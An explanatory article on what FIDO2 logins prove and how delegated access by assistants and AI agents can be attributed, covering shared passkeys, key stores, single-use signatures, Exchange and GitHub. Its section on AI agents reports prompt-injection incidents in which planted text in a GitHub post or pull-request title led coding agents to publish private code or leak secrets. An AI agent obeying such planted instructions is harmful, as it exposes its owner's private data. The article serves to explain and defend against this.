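# Delegated credentials and attribution: what research on delegating FIDO2 logins implies for AI agents acting on a person's accounts

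## What a FIDO2 login proves, and what attributing an action requires

Delegated account access means that an account's owner lets another person or a program act on the account. For example, an assistant might order supplies through a manager's account, or a daughter might pay her father's bills through his bank's website. The delegate is the person or software that acts for the account owner, and the delegate's authority comes from the owner. The relying party, or service, is the website or application that checks the login and carries out the action.

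The simplest way to delegate is to hand over the login, but the service then records everything the delegate does as the owner's actions. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that giving personal and work credentials to AI agents has quickly become common and leaves gaps in accountability. The gaps matter most in areas such as finance and health records, where a service needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny an action. The size of the gap depends on what a login proves. A password shows only that someone knew a secret, while FIDO2 gives the service cryptographic evidence, so FIDO2 is the better case for examining the limits of what any login can prove.

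FIDO2 is an open standard, maintained by an industry body called the FIDO Alliance, for logging in with cryptographic keys. It has two parts, as Casagrande and Antonioli explain in *CTRAPS* (2024). WebAuthn governs the exchange between the service and the browser, and CTAP governs the exchange between the browser and the authenticator, which is the device or software that holds the private keys and signs with them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the current version of WebAuthn, *Web Authentication* Level 3 (2026), as a Recommendation, or finished standard, on 25 August 2026. It remains compatible with Levels 1 and 2, which date from March 2019 and April 2021. Most people encounter FIDO2 as passkeys. A passkey is a key pair that an authenticator makes for one service, and its private key signs that service's login challenges. More than 400 million Google accounts had a passkey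 by May 2024, according to *SoK*, a survey of web authentication by Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024).

### Registration

Suppose Ana is logged in to her account at an office supplier, perhaps with an old password, and wants to add a passkey. The supplier's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes and sends it to her browser, along with the site's domain name and an opaque identifier for her account. The browser adds the origin (the web address of the page that made the request) and passes the request to an authenticator, which may be a USB security key, a chip in her phone or software.

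The authenticator requires a gesture, such as a touch or a fingerprint, and then creates a new key pair for this site alone. It keeps the private key and returns the public key with a credential identifier. The server checks that the response contains its own challenge and an origin it expects, then stores the public key in Ana's account record. From then on, the key identifies the account. The exchange doesn't establish who Ana is, so the supplier's belief that the key is hers is only as reliable as the method that identified her beforehand, in this case the old password.

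At this point the authenticator can also supply attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware or software that holds the key. Usually, the manufacturer has built a separate attestation key into the device, and the device signs the new public key with it. The supplier can then check the make and model against a list it trusts. Devices of the same model often share one attestation key, so the evidence identifies the model but not Ana's own unit. Some authenticators have no attestation key and sign with the new private key instead, and others offer no attestation at all. W3C notes that in both cases the service gets no guarantee about how the authenticator behaves.

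That is normal for members of the public. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the US government's login guidelines, tells agencies not to turn people away from public-facing sites for lack of attestation. Few consumer products offer it, and requiring it would push users towards methods that are easier to phish.

### Login

When Ana comes back, the steps are these.

1. The supplier's server generates a new random challenge and sends it to her browser.
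2. The browser assembles a short record, the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge, the origin of the page and a note of whether the page sits inside another site's frame.
3. The browser computes a SHA-256 hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the client data and gives it to the authenticator with the site's domain name. The authenticator looks for a key that it made for exactly that domain and asks Ana for a gesture.
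4. The authenticator writes its own record, the authenticator data. In the simplest case this is 37 bytes long: 32 for a hash of the domain name, one for a set of flags and four for a counter.
5. The authenticator joins the two pieces and signs them with the private key *sk*:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{authenticator data} \;\|\; \text{SHA-256}(\text{client data})\big)$$

6. The server finds the matching public key in Ana's account record and verifies the signature. It also checks the challenge, the origin, the domain hash and the flags.

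The fresh challenge stops anyone from replaying an old signature. The origin makes the scheme resistant to phishing because the browser, not Ana, fills it in. If she lands on a convincing copy of the supplier's site, the browser fills in the copy's address, and the authenticator has no key for it. Level 3 loosens this restriction for companies that own several domains by letting a service publish a list of related origins where the same passkey works.

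The counter is meant to detect copied keys. An authenticator that supports it raises the number with every signature, and the server compares the new value with the last one it stored. W3C calls a number that fails to rise "a signal, but not proof" of a clone, because a malfunction or two responses arriving out of order would look the same. The mismatch also doesn't show whether the original or the copy made the latest signature. Many services will get no signal at all, because an authenticator without a counter always sends zero. For attribution, the counter can at best raise the suspicion that two parties hold the key.

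Making a separate key for each service also protects privacy through unlinkability, which means that keys used at different services cannot be recognised as belonging to the same holder. If two suppliers compared their databases, they could not tell from the public keys that both accounts were Ana's, although her email address would still link them. An attestation key unique to her device would also link the accounts, which is one reason for sharing attestation keys across a model. Casagrande and Antonioli found another weakness, in CTAP. A hostile device close to a security key can pose as a browser, query the key and use the credentials in the response to track its owner. This attack requires being near Ana's key and does not let two services match her keys from their records. Unlinkability also matters for delegation, where the aim is to make a delegate recognisable to one service without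 making it traceable across all of them.

### What the two flags mean

Two of the flags concern the person at the authenticator. User presence means that someone made a gesture, such as touching the authenticator or bringing a wireless security key within range of the reader. User verification means that the authenticator checked a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. The check happens locally, and the service receives only the resulting bit. CTAP lets a browser ask for a signature without a presence test, but a service that follows W3C's procedure rejects any login without the presence flag. The service can choose whether to require the verification flag as well.

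The second flag does not prove that Ana herself logged in. Under the W3C standard, user verification gives the service no "concrete identification of the user". Two logins that both carry the flag indicate that the same user performed them, but the standard counts several people who share an authenticator as one user. It gives the example of a device on which more than one person has enrolled a fingerprint, or whose PIN more than one person knows. If Ben, Ana's assistant, has a fingerprint on her office tablet, his login and hers both carry the flag, and the supplier cannot tell them apart.

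The flags are also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. A service can judge whether to trust them only from what it knows about the device, which mostly means attestation. W3C allows authenticators that consist entirely of software, and it warns that their authenticator data may deserve no more trust than data from the browser. A program could set both bits with nobody present and still produce a valid signature, and without attestation the supplier has no cryptographic way to rule this out.

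A valid login therefore proves that the holder of a particular private key signed a fresh challenge for this site. If the authenticator works as the standard prescribes, the login also proves that someone made a gesture. It does not prove who made it, which matters in practice because people can share passkeys. NIST advises agencies to assume that people may be sharing any passkey that can sync between devices.

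### After the login

The login also doesn't prove who acts after it. Once the server has verified the signature, it typically sets a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to each later request, and the passkey plays no further part in the session. Anyone at Ana's keyboard, and any software with access to her browser, can then act as Ana without logging in. Malicious code running on the supplier's own pages is as bad, and W3C warns that it can undo every guarantee WebAuthn offers.

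A careful supplier could ask for a second passkey signature at checkout. W3C describes a login signature as consent to a specific transaction, "such as logging in, or completing a purchase". This narrows the gap, because someone with access to the authenticator must then make a gesture at the time of the order. But the signed data has no standard field for goods or prices. It contains a random challenge, and only the supplier's records link that challenge to the order. The authenticator receives the client data as a hash, so it could not show Ana the order even if it had a screen.

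### Authentication, authorization and attribution

A login establishes authentication, but not authorization or attribution. Authentication shows that someone controls a credential. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues), NIST's standard, defines it by control over an authenticator, not by who a person is. Authorization determines what the service will allow that party to do. Attribution means establishing from evidence which party performed an action and under whose authority.

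Either authorization or attribution can easily exist without the other. Ben may have Ana's full permission to spend up to 500 euros while the supplier doesn't know he exists. His order is then authorized, at least between the two of them, but the supplier can't attribute it to him. If Ben instead logs in under his own name and orders something Ana never approved, the supplier can easily attribute the order to him, but he had no authority to place it.

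OAuth is a family of standards that let software use a service within stated limits and without the owner's password. One of them, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to act for someone else, impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, A appears to the service only as B, the account owner: "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token." Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative. The standard also defines a token field that names the acting party.

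Impersonation in this sense need not be fraud, since Ana may have asked for it. Jones and colleagues point out that the right to impersonate can also be narrow in scope, short in duration or good for a single use. It is therefore easy to overlook that a product advertising "limited access" for assistants or agents may still rely on impersonation. A credential that expires in an hour and has a 500-euro spending limit is safer than Ana's password, but if it presents its holder as Ana, the supplier still cannot tell who used it.

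### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as produce text. It receives a goal, chooses steps towards it, and operates tools such as a browser or a company's ordering system, often without a person checking each step. NIST stresses in its post that these steps are hard to predict, because an agent may try several ways to reach the same goal and use data or tools its owner did not expect.

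In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Ganesan (2026) collects several incidents in *Agent Authenticator*, a design for giving agents their own keys. In one from 2025, a malicious post in a public GitHub project caused a coding agent to read private projects and publish their contents. The agent's single access token covered everything its user could reach. In another, from 2026, the title of a proposed code change alone made several agents leak secrets.

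Ganesan argues that an autonomous process cannot operate FIDO2 passkeys, because they require a human gesture for every signature and give a program no way to enrol. This is true of authenticators that follow the standard, but a software authenticator could fake the gesture and be accepted by any service that does not check attestation. In practice, agents mostly avoid the passkey by working inside a session the owner has opened, or by using a password or a long-lived key. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. He lists "missing attribution" among the recurring failures, meaning that services cannot tell the agent's actions from its owner's and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it.

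When an agent orders the wrong thing, there is also more to find out than when Ben does. Ana can ask Ben why he did it, but an agent's mistake may come from her instruction, the agent's misreading of it, or a sentence that a stranger hid in a product description. An investigator must first establish that the agent placed the order, though that alone doesn't show which of these was the cause.

### One order, two delegates

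Ana logs in to the supplier with her passkey at 9:02, using her fingerprint, and leaves the session open. At 9:40 an order for 480 euros of toner goes through. Ben might have placed it from her computer, or an AI agent might have placed it through her browser after she told it to restock the printer room. The supplier's records can be identical in both cases, showing Ana's account, a valid login with both flags present, and an order 38 minutes later.

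Five questions bring out what is missing, and they apply to any mechanism that promises to do better.

1. Whose account was used? Ana's, in both versions. An ordinary login answers this one well.

2. Who acted? The supplier cannot say. For Ben a good answer would be his name, or at least an identifier that is his alone. For the agent, the name of the product would be too little, because the same software may be running for thousands of other customers. The supplier needs something that picks out the agent working for Ana.

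3. Who gave the authority, and within what limits? Ana may have told Ben to buy toner and nothing else, or set the agent a ceiling of 500 euros. Those limits exist in a conversation or a settings page that the supplier never sees. It can neither enforce them nor show afterwards that the order respected them.

4. Who can check this without trusting the party concerned? Anyone with the public key and the signed data can verify Ana's login signature. But W3C's procedure has no step in which the service keeps that signature after checking it, and a court that received it would still have to take the supplier's word that the key was Ana's, since the link between key and account is an entry in the supplier's database. The order is only a line in the supplier's log. Ana is no better placed: she has nothing to show that it was not her.

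5. Can this delegate alone be cut off? Not here. Ben and the agent are using Ana's session, and ending it logs her out too. Withdrawing a passkey is no finer an instrument. Each service has to delete the key from its own records, and NIST notes that FIDO2 has no central revocation list of the kind that exists for certificates. If Ben holds a copy of Ana's passkey, which some providers' sharing features now make possible, deleting it at the supplier locks out both of them.

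## Letting someone else use the owner's own key

Ana can share her key with Ben or an agent by handing over her password, her passkey or an open browser session. Or she can lend it, so that the key stays inside protected hardware, which signs for the delegate within limits she has set. Either way the supplier sees only Ana, so both are impersonation. Lending gives her more control over what the delegate can do and a better chance of taking the permission back.

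### Sharing a password or a passkey

*Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (Bicakci and Uzunay, 2022) cites a survey in which 95% of respondents shared passwords, although 73% agreed that it was risky. The paper lists the difficulty of sharing FIDO2 logins among five reasons why FIDO2 would not replace passwords soon. At the time, the private key normally stayed on the phone that created it, so Ana would have had to give Ben her phone.

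A password combined with a confirmation on the phone is easier to share. Ben can type the password in another city while Ana taps "accept" at home, because nothing links her tap to the browser Ben is using. Phishers exploit the same missing link. FIDO2 adds it by sending the authenticator's signature through the browser being used to log in. This protects against phishing but also blocks this kind of remote sharing, a trade-off that Bicakci and Uzunay regard as inherent.

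Synced passkeys have since made sharing easy again. A passkey provider, such as the password manager built into a phone, copies the private key to all of Ana's devices. In *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, Büttner and Gruschka (2025) sort passkeys by whether the key stays on one device, syncs between one person's devices, can be shared with other people, or can be exported from the provider in a file. They found that Apple's password manager and most of the third-party ones let users share passkeys with other people.

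Büttner and Gruschka advise treating any shared passkey as irrevocably shared. If a key never leaves its chip, Ana can get it back by getting the device back. A synced key can't stay inside such a chip because the provider has to be able to copy it, so malicious software or a determined user can read it from the device's memory. If the provider lets Ana withdraw the passkey from Ben, that removes it from his password manager but not any copy he has already extracted, and she can't find out whether he made one. Büttner and Gruschka are particularly concerned about companies, where a former employee might keep access this way. Ana's only reliable remedy is still to delete the passkey at the supplier and register a new one.

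### What the owner can see and undo

In *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues examined how people could abuse passkeys at 19 services against someone they know. A partner, relative or colleague can often pick up the victim's phone and may know the PIN. Two of the researchers acted out the roles of abuser and victim on test accounts, following fixed steps on ordinary phones and computers. Most of the results also apply to willing delegation, because the researchers used the same sharing features that Ana would use to give Ben access.

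The researchers found three ways to copy a passkey on Apple devices: sending it by AirDrop, adding it to a shared password group, or signing in to the victim's iCloud account on a second device. The second device can keep its copy after signing out. The copied passkeys worked at all 12 services where the researchers could test them.

Sites differed in what they showed the owner afterwards. At Amazon, eBay, TikTok and Twitter, the account pages looked the same as before the other person logged in. Adobe, Intuit, LinkedIn, Roblox and Samsung might list an unfamiliar login, but they gave no time for it, and an intruder could fake any device details shown. GitHub, Google and Microsoft showed when each passkey was last used, so an attentive owner could notice a login made while she was asleep.

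Removing the other person's access was harder. Deleting the passkey from the owner's phone leaves the copy working, so the owner has to revoke it at the service. Even then, a session opened with the copy may continue. Amazon ended such sessions within five minutes, but at Adobe, GitHub, LinkedIn and Samsung they were still valid an hour later. The researchers timed this only twice per service, and they began their work in early 2024, so the details may have changed. Changing the password cancelled existing passkeys only at eBay. The researchers found no way to shut out a copied passkey on TikTok.

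Adding another person's fingerprint to the owner's device has much the same effect as giving that person a copy of the passkey. Daffalla and colleagues added an extra fingerprint on a Mac, a Windows computer and an Android phone. On each device, it unlocked the passkeys for all ten services they tried. None of the three systems notified the owner. The Mac and the phone listed the fingerprints as "Finger 1" and "Finger 2", and Windows 10 did not list them at all.

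Ben could instead register a second passkey of his own on Ana's account. The researchers tested this as an attack too, and it worked at 10 of the 12 services. The other two, TikTok and Twitter, allow only one passkey per account. For honest delegation, a second passkey is clearly better than a copy of Ana's. The service stores both public keys, and each login signature verifies under only one of them, so the service can identify which key was used. Ana can usually revoke Ben's key and keep hers.

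However, services make little use of this. Daffalla and colleagues looked closely at the account pages of six services, and none clearly linked a passkey to a device or session. A user could also fake many of the labels. Ben's passkey also lets him do everything Ana can, including lock her out. At 11 of the 12 services, someone logged in as the owner could revoke the owner's passkey.

### Access tokens and API keys for agents

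To give software access, people more often share a personal access token or an API key. Both are long strings that Ana generates in her account settings and pastes into a program, and the service accepts them in place of a login. According to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, such a string doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. An API key usually gives access to a service's whole interface, while a token may carry some limits. People often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs.

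Ganesan reports that 88% of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers need credentials, 53% use static keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. These figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a post by the security company Astrix dated 15 October 2025.

These numbers are rougher than they look when others quote them. Skverer's team searched GitHub, downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify the credentials each file mentioned, without examining the code. Skverer thinks the model probably misjudged the yes-or-no question behind the 88%. That figure is the sum of the 53%, the 8.5% and another 26.4% of servers whose credentials the model could not classify. Among the servers it could classify, about 86% use static credentials and 14% use OAuth.

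The size of the sample is also unclear. Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories contained no real server, and he puts the sample at 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers, which would be about 3,800, not 5,205. Astrix also sells products that address the problem. Still, only a very large error would reverse the finding that static keys are far more common than OAuth.

The services are partly the reason. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that not every service users want to connect supports it. If a service issues only API keys, the developer of a connector has to ask for one. Ana can reduce the damage by creating a separate key for each tool, if the supplier allows it. She can then revoke one key without disturbing the others, although the supplier would still identify each key only as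 Ana's.

NIST objects to all such sharing because accountability is lost when the service can check only Ana's identity and permissions, not the agent's. The same happens when an agent runs on her laptop under her user account, because every command it gives carries her authorization. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

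This is easier inside a company, which can register the agents its staff use. A shop that serves the public has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may struggle to tell the agent from a human. NIST mentions that standards bodies such as the FIDO Alliance are in the early stages of exploring agent authenticators that could be bound to a user's identity. It expects credential sharing to keep spreading unless the secure method is also easy. Agents may also ask for credentials themselves. MCP lets them request more information from the user during a task, and the protocol includes a warning to developers not to use this feature for sensitive data.

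### An agent in the owner's browser

Ana can also give an agent access without handing over any secret. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a court opinion's description of how it works. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser does. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. According to a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others submitted to the court, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

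Amazon therefore receives the order from the customer's computer, in a session the customer opened. The agent doesn't need a copy of the passkey, and revoking the passkey wouldn't stop it while the session lasts.

Amazon objected and sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's docket page *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August.

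The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant as a tool. They wrote that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

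The two companies also disagreed about how to characterize the agent. Perplexity compared it to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo, the judges did not settle this and held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

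The ruling fits what an ordinary log would show, since both name the customer. But it is a preliminary ruling on a narrow question about access, and it does not settle who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon can still set conditions for using its site, and it is now invoking them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture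 and store customers' credentials. Amazon also has commercial reasons, and complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Meta had already said at Muse's launch that it keeps whatever users share, including passwords, in secure storage, where the assistant can use it without seeing it. This may well protect against theft, but it doesn't help with attribution, because Amazon still receives a login by the customer when Muse uses the password. Amazon can evidently recognise Muse, since it blocks it, but it might not notice an agent that behaved more like a person.

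### Lending a key from a cloud store

Once Ana has shared a key, she has no hold over how the other party uses it. Kurnikov, Mannan and colleagues (2018), in *Keys in the Clouds*, avoid this with an online service that keeps a person's private keys and signs on request. They built it on Intel SGX, a processor feature that creates an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operator of the machine cannot read. They connected it to two programs for signing and encrypting email, not to FIDO2 logins, but the mechanism would be similar. It works like this:

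1. Ana's software asks the enclave for attestation, which here means signed evidence of exactly which code is running inside it. The software then sets up an encrypted channel to the enclave.
2. Ana logs in with a username and password and tells the enclave to generate a key pair. The private key stays inside.
3. She sends a "delegate" command with the key's identifier, Ben's username and the limits, which can be a period of time, a number of uses or both. The enclave checks that they fit the key's own policy, so that a key that expires in June cannot go to Ben until July. It then adds a section for Ben to that policy.
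4. When Ben needs a signature, he logs in under his own username and sends a hash of the message.
5. The enclave checks the request against Ben's section and writes a log entry before it signs.
6. Ben receives a signature made with Ana's key. Ana can inspect the log with an "audit" command and end the arrangement with "undelegate".

Ben can't change his limits or delegate the key to anyone else. He could tell a friend his password, and the enclave would then treat the friend as Ben. An agent can have its own username, with tighter limits than Ben's.

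The big improvement over a shared passkey is that Ana can withdraw Ben's access, because he has never held the private key and has no copy to keep. Even a thief who learned Ana's password could obtain signatures only until she reset it. This protection depends on the enclave keeping the key secret. Researchers had already shown that attackers could learn secrets from SGX indirectly, for example by watching how a program uses memory, and Kurnikov and colleagues rely on Intel's hardened cryptographic libraries to protect the keys. Signing is fast enough to be practical, taking about 15 milliseconds, not counting the network, compared with 1,282 milliseconds for a smart card.

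The limits are crude, though. The enclave can count signatures and check the time, but it receives only a hash, so it can't inspect what Ben is signing. Ana can allow him one signature before noon, but she can't restrict it to a toner order of up to 500 euros.

The log also has limits as evidence. Each entry contains the time, the key, the type of operation, and the input and output values. There is no separate field for the caller's name, but the username is an input to a signing request, so a log that keeps every input would include it. Only the key's owner can request the log, and Kurnikov and colleagues don't describe any signature on it that would let Ana prove to someone else that she hadn't made up an entry.

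### What the service can tell from the signature

The prototype can sign with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme that is also common in FIDO2. The formulas show why a service can't detect the delegate. Ana's private key is a number *d*. Her public key is the point *Q = dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *n* is the number of distinct multiples of *G*. To sign a message with hash *z*, the enclave picks a random number *k* and computes two numbers:

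$$r = x(kG) \bmod n, \qquad s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

Here *x* stands for the first coordinate of a point. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature, and the service accepts it if

$$r = x\big(zs^{-1}G + rs^{-1}Q\big) \bmod n$$

This works because the point in the brackets is *kG* again. The service checks the signature using only the hash and Ana's public key, neither of which identifies who requested the signature. If the enclave signed a login challenge for Ben, the supplier's server would accept the signature as if Ana had requested it. Ana's limits would still apply, but the supplier could not identify the delegate.

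Another weakness of a FIDO2 login through such a store is that the enclave could not check whether the flags for user presence and user verification were true. Other software would have to assemble the authenticator data, which includes those flags, and the enclave would receive only the hash of the result.

### Signatures that work only once

More recent work tries to delegate exactly one signature, like handing over a signed blank cheque. This is difficult because anyone can copy digital information. If Ana gives Ben a secret number that lets him sign, mathematics alone does not stop him from using it twice, so something else has to enforce the limit.

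*Single-Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts* (2022) uses a blockchain for this. In the basic scheme, Ana picks a random number and publishes a signed commitment to it through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). The commitment fixes the number without revealing it. She then gives Ben the number, which lets him produce one signature. Ben could also pass the number to a stranger, who could sign in his place, so another version of the scheme lets only a delegate Ana has chosen sign.

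In this scheme, the owner's signatures and the delegate's have identical distributions, a property called transparency, so even someone who studied thousands of them could not tell which were Ben's. The supplier in the cloud store cannot recognise the delegate either, but that is a side effect of using an ordinary signature. This scheme is designed to be transparent, and the paper proves that it is. The paper discusses accountability only as a possible extension.

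Zhu, Hanzlik and Valta (2024) apply the idea to web logins in *Delegating FIDO Credentials Using Single-use ECDSA Signatures*, which shows how an owner can delegate a FIDO credential to someone else. They consider the earlier constructions impractical because these need non-standard signature schemes and secure hardware that does not exist. Their construction produces ECDSA signatures and relies on the keystores of ordinary smartphones, the protected hardware that holds a phone's private keys.

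The scheme adds only one assumption to an ordinary FIDO login, that the delegate trusts the keystore to be secure. The service doesn't have to trust anything new, so the scheme is far easier to introduce than one that needs every website's cooperation. But the supplier also learns nothing about the delegate, because it just checks an ECDSA signature against the public key in Ana's account, as it always does.

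If a prompt injection takes over an agent after it has logged in with a single-use right, the attacker can't use that right to log in again later. But the right limits only the number of signatures, and one signature can open a session in which the agent places any number of orders. It would limit orders only at a supplier that required a new signature at each checkout.

### The 480-euro order with a shared or lent key

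If Ben places the toner order with a copy of Ana's passkey, the supplier records another login by Ana shortly before 9:40, which she might notice if the supplier displays it. An agent working in her open browser doesn't add a login. Ana has no technical way to stop either delegate from spending more than 500 euros.

Now suppose Ana uses a cloud key store adapted to FIDO2. She has given Ben and the agent one signature each, valid until noon. The agent requests its signature at 9:38, and the enclave signs and reduces the agent's remaining uses to zero. The supplier records a login by Ana at 9:38 and an order at 9:40. This time Ana can check the enclave's log and, if it keeps the username, see that the agent, not Ben, opened the session. She can withdraw the agent's permission without affecting Ben's access or her own. But the open session continues until the supplier ends it, and the key store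 would not have stopped an order for 4,800 euros.

With a single-use signature instead of the store, the login uses up the agent's right, so Ana has nothing to revoke afterward. The supplier's log looks the same. Ana knows whom she gave the right to, but she can't be sure who used it unless the scheme ties the right to that delegate.

If Ana disputes the order, the supplier can point to a login that verified under her public key. She can offer at most a log that only she could request, with no signature from the enclave to show that it is genuine.

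## Delegate accounts provided by the service itself

If Ana shares or lends her key, the supplier can record only her identity. The supplier can fix this by giving Ben his own login and storing his permission to use it on Ana's account. This is called application-level delegation because the service's own software manages the delegation. FIDO2 needs no changes, since Ben logs in with an ordinary passkey.

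A delegate account can meet the two conditions that Bucci, Caballero and colleagues use to separate delegation from impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. Ana must be able to revoke Ben's permission without revoking any other she has given, and the service must be able to attribute Ben's use of the account to Ben.

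### From invitation to removal

At the office supplier, the process could work like this:

1. Ana enters Ben's email address in her account settings and chooses what he may do, for example view invoices and place orders of up to 500 euros. The supplier emails Ben a link.
2. Ben accepts, using an account he already has at the supplier or a new one. The supplier stores an entry that contains Ana's account, Ben's account, his permissions and perhaps an end date.
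3. Ben registers a passkey on his own account. Ana never handles his private key, and he never handles hers.
4. When Ben wants to order something, he logs in as himself and selects Ana's account. For each request, the server looks for an entry that links the two accounts and covers the action. If there is none, it refuses.
5. If the entry covers the action, the server carries it out and writes a log entry with both accounts in it.
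6. To remove Ben, Ana deletes the entry. Both passkeys go on working, but Ben's now opens only his own account.

The server checks permission for every request, so removing Ben can take effect in the middle of his session. By contrast, some sessions opened with a copied passkey continued after the passkey was revoked.

The invitation is the weak point because the supplier identifies Ben only as the person who opened the link. If Ana mistypes the address, a stranger can accept and register a passkey. Ben also has to register his passkey himself, whereas some FIDO2 delegation schemes let the owner register one on the delegate's behalf.

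### Send As and Send on Behalf in Microsoft Exchange

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, offers both impersonation and delegation as settings for the same mailbox. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* describes three permissions. Full Access lets a delegate open the mailbox and read, add or delete messages, but not send any. Send As and Send on Behalf let the delegate send messages from the owner's address, but not read the owner's mail.

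Suppose Ana's company uses Exchange and Ben orders the toner by email. The result depends on which sending permission he has.

| | Send As | Send on Behalf |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier sees | A message from Ana | A message from Ben on behalf of Ana |
| "From" field | Ana | Ana |
| "Sender" field | Ana | Ben |
| Who can grant it for Ana's mailbox | An administrator | Ana or an administrator |
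| Action in the company's log | SendAs | SendOnBehalf |

According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, a program that sends mail through Microsoft's programming interface only has to put Ana's address in the "from" field. The service fills in the "sender" field according to the permissions of the user who signed in, so Ben can't hide his name by leaving it out. If he has neither permission, the service rejects the message with an error.

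If Ben has both permissions, Exchange always uses Send As, so an administrator who gives Ben Send As for an unrelated reason also removes his name from the messages he sends for Ana.

With Send As, the supplier knows as little as if Ben had borrowed Ana's passkey. Ana's company knows more, because Ben signed in under his own account. Microsoft's mailbox audit log, which is on by default, distinguishes actions by owners, delegates and administrators and includes both kinds of sending. Administrators can search it by mailbox or by the delegate's account. The same message is therefore impersonation from the supplier's point of view and delegation from the company's, and the supplier has to ask the company to find out who wrote the order.

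A company may not be able to determine from its Exchange logs what a delegate did. Exchange keeps these audit records for 90 days by default, and administrators can exempt a user from logging. If an organisation's mailboxes are spread across several geographic regions, the log also omits what a delegate does in a shared mailbox in another region.

To revoke a permission, an administrator deletes Ben from the list for that permission, which Microsoft estimates takes two minutes. The other delegates keep their access. However, the permissions are coarse. Either of the two sending permissions lets a delegate send an order for 4,800 euros as well as a lunch invitation.

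### Several passkeys on one account

If a service has no delegate accounts, Ben can often register his own passkey on Ana's account. In *FIDO2 the Rescue?*, Würsching, Putz and colleagues (2023) argue that this option could make delegation a strength of FIDO2.

In a lab study, 87 people registered and logged in to a test website on an iPhone, 45 with a fingerprint and 42 with a wireless security key. Afterwards they explained which of their own accounts they would or wouldn't protect this way. About seven people, 7% of the fingerprint group and 10% of the security-key group, gave shared accounts as a reason not to. One wrote that it would be difficult if another person needed to log in.

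Würsching and colleagues reply that FIDO2 already allows several authenticators per account, so each delegate could register their own instead of borrowing the owner's. Services would have to start using this feature for delegation and let owners revoke each authenticator separately. The study shows that a few people worry about the problem, but it didn't test this solution because nobody in the lab delegated an account.

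The service can tell the keys apart, but attribution needs two things that FIDO2 doesn't supply. First, the service has to record which key opened a session and attach that record to every order placed in the session. None of the account pages Daffalla and colleagues studied made clear which key had opened which session. Second, the service has to know who holds the key. A label such as "Ben's phone" is only text that someone typed, and Ben may have shared the passkey with someone else.

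A supplier could store the holder's verified identity and a spending limit with each key, so that Ben's passkey no longer gave him all of Ana's powers. The supplier would then have built delegate accounts, even if it called them something else.

### Accounts for AI agents

A service can also give an agent an account, as GitHub, which hosts software projects, does for its own coding agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that every commit (a recorded change to the code) lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Each commit has a permanent link to the log of the session in which Copilot made the change.

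Companies can also search an audit log covering the last 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists its main fields: the action, a marker showing that the actor is an AI agent, an identifier for the agent's session, and the person who initiated the event. The session identifier and the person's name together identify one piece of work, which the name "Copilot" alone would not. Unlike the office supplier, GitHub runs both the agent and the service, so it can observe who started a task without relying on another company to report it.

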